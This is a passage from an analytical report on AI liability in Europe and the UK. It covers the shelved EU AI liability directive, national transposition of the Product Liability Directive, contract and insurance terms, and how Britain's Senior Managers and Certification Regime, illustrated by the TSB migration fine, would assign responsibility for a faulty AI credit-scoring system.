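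Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that in October 2026 Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. In the same debate, the centre-right Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari said that Europe's AI companies were already losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and that MEPs who wanted more rules were on a "different planet". Some in industry had welcomed the withdrawal as a way to "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

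Those who want the law back include Axel Voss, a German MEP from Kokalari's own political group who led Parliament's work on the proposal. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). In the debate described in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* (Stieffatre), he had argued that one set of rules would be easier for companies than 27 national liability laws. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that a fine can punish a company without compensating victims, and that proving fault and causation remains difficult.

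The Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like a faulty phone charger. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, used the charger comparison to argue for a new law. If a charger explodes, she said, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. The stronger argument for a new law is that the directive leaves out some people, such as a patient whose hospital was careless or a job applicant who suffered discrimination.

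Reviving the old proposal would help them only partly, because they would still need to prove fault. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. If such a regime covered operators, the patient would not have to prove that his hospital was careless. This would make compensation simpler, but the hospital might have to pay for errors it could not have prevented.

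### Which countries are ready

Each member state has to pass its own law to put the Product Liability Directive into effect by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found in September that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

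Delay affects victims because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it. A patient injured by a new AI device in Austria in January might have to rely on the older law, while a patient in Germany with the same injury could use the new presumptions. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, Northern Ireland must implement the directive by the same deadline.

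EU countries may not make the rules stricter or weaker except where the directive allows it. The directive lets them keep existing exceptions to the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether, so a vendor whose system learned dangerous behaviour could use it in Germany but not in Finland. National law also determines compensation for pain and suffering.

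Some draft national laws may go further than the directive permits. Finland and Sweden propose to presume a defect or causation when proof is difficult, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, find this particularly concerning and expect claimants to sue wherever the rules suit them best. They also note that Denmark wants to keep its own rules on distributors' liability.

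Business groups mainly object to the presumptions and to these national differences. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to issue guidance on when courts should presume a defect or causation. At the Forum's March 2026 meeting, business leaders and lawyers warned of more litigation and a fragmented market. The request for guidance is reasonable, since a vendor can't easily predict what a judge will consider excessively difficult to prove. But a precise definition would probably become outdated as AI systems changed, and one that was too narrow would leave victims no better off than before.

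### Contracts beneath the law

Contracts between vendors and operators often decide who finally bears a loss. The usual terms include a liability cap, which limits the sum one party can recover from the other, and a disclaimer that the output may be wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses or legal liability. The directive prevents a company from using any of these terms to limit what it owes an injured person:

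| Term | Effect on an injured person's claim under the directive | Effect between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | None | May limit what one recovers from the other |
| Disclaimer or instruction to check every output | Cannot exclude liability or cure a defect, but the court considers a product's instructions | May show who broke the contract |
| Indemnity | None | Moves the final cost to whoever gave the promise |
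| Agreement not to seek recourse from a small software supplier | None | Leaves the cost with the company that used the supplier's software |

An indemnity can therefore leave the hospital paying for a claim against the device maker. Suppose the hospital had promised the device maker to cover any claim that arises when a nurse fails to check a result. The patient could still collect €300,000 from the device maker, but the device maker could then demand that money from the hospital, if national law enforces the promise. A cap on the device maker's liability would hurt the hospital if the patient successfully sued the hospital instead. If the contract set the cap at one year's fees of €60,000, the hospital might have to bear the other €240,000. The hospital could recover more if national law let it take over the patient's own claim against the device maker, to which the cap doesn't apply.

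Such terms may be fair when the operator agreed to them freely and controls the risk. But a large vendor can impose them on a hospital that has no influence over the software, which weakens the vendor's incentive to fix it. The directive only ensures that the terms don't reduce the patient's compensation.

Consumers have less protection when they only lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover these losses, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. Contract and consumer protection law determine whether such a term binds a consumer.

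Insurance affects whether the liable company can pay. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an industry notice to insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

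Other insurers see a market in covering AI risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how well the system performed at the start, so vendors that want cover have a reason to measure and record that performance.

An insurance exclusion for AI claims doesn't cancel the policyholder's liability, but it can leave someone who wins in court without full compensation. If the device maker had this exclusion and only €40,000 in assets, the patient could still collect the rest from the software company. If his only claim were against a small clinic with the same exclusion, he might never receive most of his compensation.

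## British bank rules: a named manager for each responsibility

Product liability law determines which company pays for a defect, but not who inside the company should have prevented it. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires each bank to name in advance the senior manager responsible for each important part of its business. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, a regulator can fine the manager personally. The regime covers any AI that a bank uses, though it has no special rules for AI.

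Two regulators enforce these rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, focuses on the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses on how financial firms treat their customers.

### Why banks have to name people

The regime is a response to the 2008 financial crisis. By early 2013 the authorities had fined only one senior executive of HBOS, a large bank that had needed rescuing. That year a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming they had not known what was happening, or that a committee had made the decision. This problem of many hands was worse because nobody had recorded in advance who was supposed to do what.

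Since March 2016 every senior manager at a bank has had a statement of responsibilities, which lists what she answers for. Regulators require banks to assign certain responsibilities to somebody. According to the Bank of England, one of these is compliance with the outsourcing rules. A firm-wide responsibilities map shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom, so that the bank and its regulators can look for gaps.

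A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the job. Each year, the bank itself certifies that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their work. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone else, so a British loan officer would have to work with due care.

To penalise a senior manager for a failure in her area, the regulator has to prove that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible for that part of the business, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had planned to make the manager prove that she had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before it took effect, which made penalties harder to obtain. The statement of responsibilities still makes the regulator's case much easier, because it establishes who was responsible.

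### The TSB migration

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB moved its banking systems from a platform run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. The customers' data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches were affected. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that some of TSB's 5.2 million customers waited more than six months for normal service and the bank paid £32.7 million in redress.

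Two technology companies owned by Sabadell, TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and were to run it. The PRA calls both SABIS. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS. Before joining TSB, he had been chief executive of one of the two companies.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca describes how he dealt with SABIS's assurances. On 5 April SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready, although it did not finish some of the tests until 17 April. The letter also referred to confirmations from SABIS's suppliers, but SABIS had not yet received all of them, and the suppliers had attached caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined these confirmations critically. In the memo that recommended going ahead, he stated in a single paragraph that TSB could rely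 on the letter. The board's papers did not include the letter.

A few services had moved to the new platform early and run into problems, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards. The Stack quotes the PRA's finding that, eight weeks before the main move, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS's supplier management complied with the bank's own policy.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. The PRA fined Abarca for relying too heavily on a supplier's word, but he was not reckless. He had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had always believed TSB would wait until it was ready. Because of the settlement, no tribunal has tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable person would have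 done.

The case took five years, but the evidence was much easier to find than in the Tesla trial. The bank held Abarca's statement of responsibilities, his memo and SABIS's letter, and the PRA could demand all three.

### When the supplier sells AI

Suppose the bank in the mortgage case is British, and the vendor writes that its credit-scoring system is accurate and ready to use. A manager who accepts this without asking for the test results is in much the same position as Abarca. The vendor may depend on other companies for its model or data, as SABIS depended on its suppliers, so she would also need to find out whether the vendor had checked those companies. If applicants start complaining about debts that aren't theirs, she should reassess the vendor rather than just ask for another letter. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA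 now sees a risk of firms depending too much on AI providers.

TSB's failure was obvious almost immediately, but a credit system can wrongly refuse a few people a week for years while appearing to work. TSB could have learned a lot by waiting for the remaining tests and examining the results, but checking before launch is not enough for a credit system. It may pass every test in March and be less accurate by June because the vendor has updated it or borrowers' circumstances have changed.

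The bank may also have less influence over its vendor than TSB had over SABIS, which belonged to the same group and built the platform for it. A bank that buys a standard product from a large AI company may see only what its contract allows. But this doesn't excuse the manager from acting, since she can still test the system on the bank's own past applicants, restrict its use or refuse to buy it.

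### One lending system, three managers

No senior manager has "AI" as a compulsory responsibility, and the regulators do not want to create such a role. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that the person who answers for AI is often the head of operations, but that several managers may be involved. In the mortgage case there could easily be three:

| Senior manager | What she answers for | What reasonable steps might include |
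|---|---|---|
| Chief operations officer | The vendor and the data | Reading the vendor's test results, checking how it matches names, and retesting after each update |
| Chief risk officer | Approval and monitoring of the model | Testing it on the bank's own applicants and setting an error rate at which the bank stops using it |
| Head of mortgage lending | How the bank treats applicants | Giving loan officers the underlying data and enough time, and tracing complaints to their cause |

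Suppose the bank receives 50,000 applications a year and the system attaches a stranger's debts to 100 of them. That 0.2% error rate would hardly affect the overall accuracy figures that the chief risk officer sees. If a tenth of those applicants complain, the head of lending receives ten complaints that year, probably among thousands about other things.

A better test would sample the people most at risk. If all 100 errors occur among 5,000 applicants with very common names, the error rate in that group is 2%. A random sample of 500 applications would contain about one of these errors, but a sample of 500 applicants with common names would contain about ten. The managers' duty to take reasonable steps may or may not include this test, depending on what they knew. A regulator might accept that nobody had thought of it before any complaints, but it would be hard for the managers to defend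 omitting it after several people had complained about the same mistake.

The regulator has to prove its case against each of the three managers separately, rather than dividing 100% of the blame among them, as happened with Tesla and its driver. The chief operations officer would have a weak defence if she had accepted the vendor's letter without question. The head of lending would have to justify the four minutes that loan officers get for each file. The chief risk officer might have a good defence if she had tested the model properly and been told that the data was sound.

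The most difficult case is when nobody is responsible for the name-matching. The chief operations officer may consider it part of the model, while the chief risk officer considers it part of the data. A good responsibilities map would reveal this gap before launch. At TSB, Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the bank had specified that he was responsible for SABIS. If a bank has not specified who is responsible, the regulator can still act against the bank, but it may struggle to prove that any individual was responsible.

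The regime also avoids the question of whether a credit score counts as a decision, which the European court had to settle in the SCHUFA case. A British regulator only needs to know who was responsible for the area where the bank broke the rules. But the fine does not go to the mortgage applicant, who would have to seek compensation from the bank through a complaint or a lawsuit.

### What MPs asked for and what regulators published

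In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the regulators, accused them of a "wait and see" approach to AI and concluded that they were not doing enough about its risks (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*, 2026). It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing rules apply to AI, including what the FCA expects of senior managers.

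Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, in replies published in April, all rejected the "wait and see" description and argued that existing rules already cover AI. Many firms had told the regulators the same thing in response to a 2022 discussion paper. According to the Bank of England's summary of the responses, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, they said that the regime and their own governance were sufficient, though they had an obvious interest in avoiding new rules. But TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from an industry body, asked for more clarity on how the regime applies when unregulated technology companies are involved.

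The FCA has since published a good deal:

- In July it released the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* notes its concern that accountability is becoming harder to trace between firms, senior managers, suppliers and model developers. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* adds that the review would keep the regime's foundation but adapt it.
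- On 19 October it published examples of good and poor practice, partly on governance and accountability. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence.
- On 24 November it set out its approach to AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports its reminder that a firm and its senior managers keep their obligations when an agent does the work.

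The FCA therefore met the Committee's deadline, but it may not have achieved what the Committee wanted. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October examples reveal little about what regulators expect. Managers would find it easier to follow a rule that set the number of files to test, but the right number depends on the system, and some banks would treat any official figure as the most they had to do.

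The regime may become less burdensome. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reducing the number of senior roles that need a regulator's approval and removing the certification requirement from legislation, while the regulators proposed giving firms more time to update statements of responsibilities. The extra time would save work, but statements that are months out of date would be less useful at a bank that is quickly moving tasks to AI and reorganising its staff around it.

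### Powers over critical suppliers

SABIS faced no penalty under the regime, which covers financial firms and the people who work for them. An AI vendor would normally be outside it too. Since January 2025 the regulators have had separate powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the regulators can set rules for the services it provides to financial firms, demand information and investigate it.

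The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year.

These powers would be most useful if dozens of banks depended on the same cloud company or AI model, since no single bank's manager can do much about that risk. They would do little for the mortgage applicant, because a vendor whose software wrongly refuses 100 people a year at one bank does not threaten the financial system. In that case, the bank's managers would still be the only people the regulators could pursue individually.

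### Does naming people change what they do?

The regulators have penalised few people under the regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other individuals in April 2022, and predicts more fines within two years. But a year after that count, O'Connor called the Abarca case "relatively rare". Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, paid a better-known penalty of £642,430 in 2018, but it was for trying to identify a whistleblower, so it shows little about how regulators judge a manager's supervision of technology.

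Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA is preparing to act after finding failings in how more than 200 companies use AI.

A small number of fines could mean that the regime works, because managers take care to avoid them, or that regulators find breaches too hard to prove. There is little evidence about behaviour. In the PRA's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but they were answering their regulator, and there was no comparison with similar firms outside the regime. Liu and Wu's experiment gives some reason for doubt, since physicians who read that they were fully responsible diagnosed no better than others. However, a senior manager has more opportunity to respond than those physicians did, because she has months to prepare and can hire testers or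 delay a launch.

Critics object that the regime leads managers who fear fines to collect documents showing they were careful. The TSB case suggests that documents alone don't protect them. Abarca had a letter from the supplier and had signed a formal statement, but the PRA treated both as evidence that he had not looked closely enough.

Naming one person for work that many people share could also make her a scapegoat. Abarca does not fit Elish's moral crumple zone well, because he had the authority to question SABIS. An AI case could be less fair if a bank named a manager as responsible for its lending system without giving her the staff to test it or the power to switch it off. The regulator would have to consider this when deciding what she could reasonably have done. Her best evidence would be her written requests for the staff and powers that the bank refused her.
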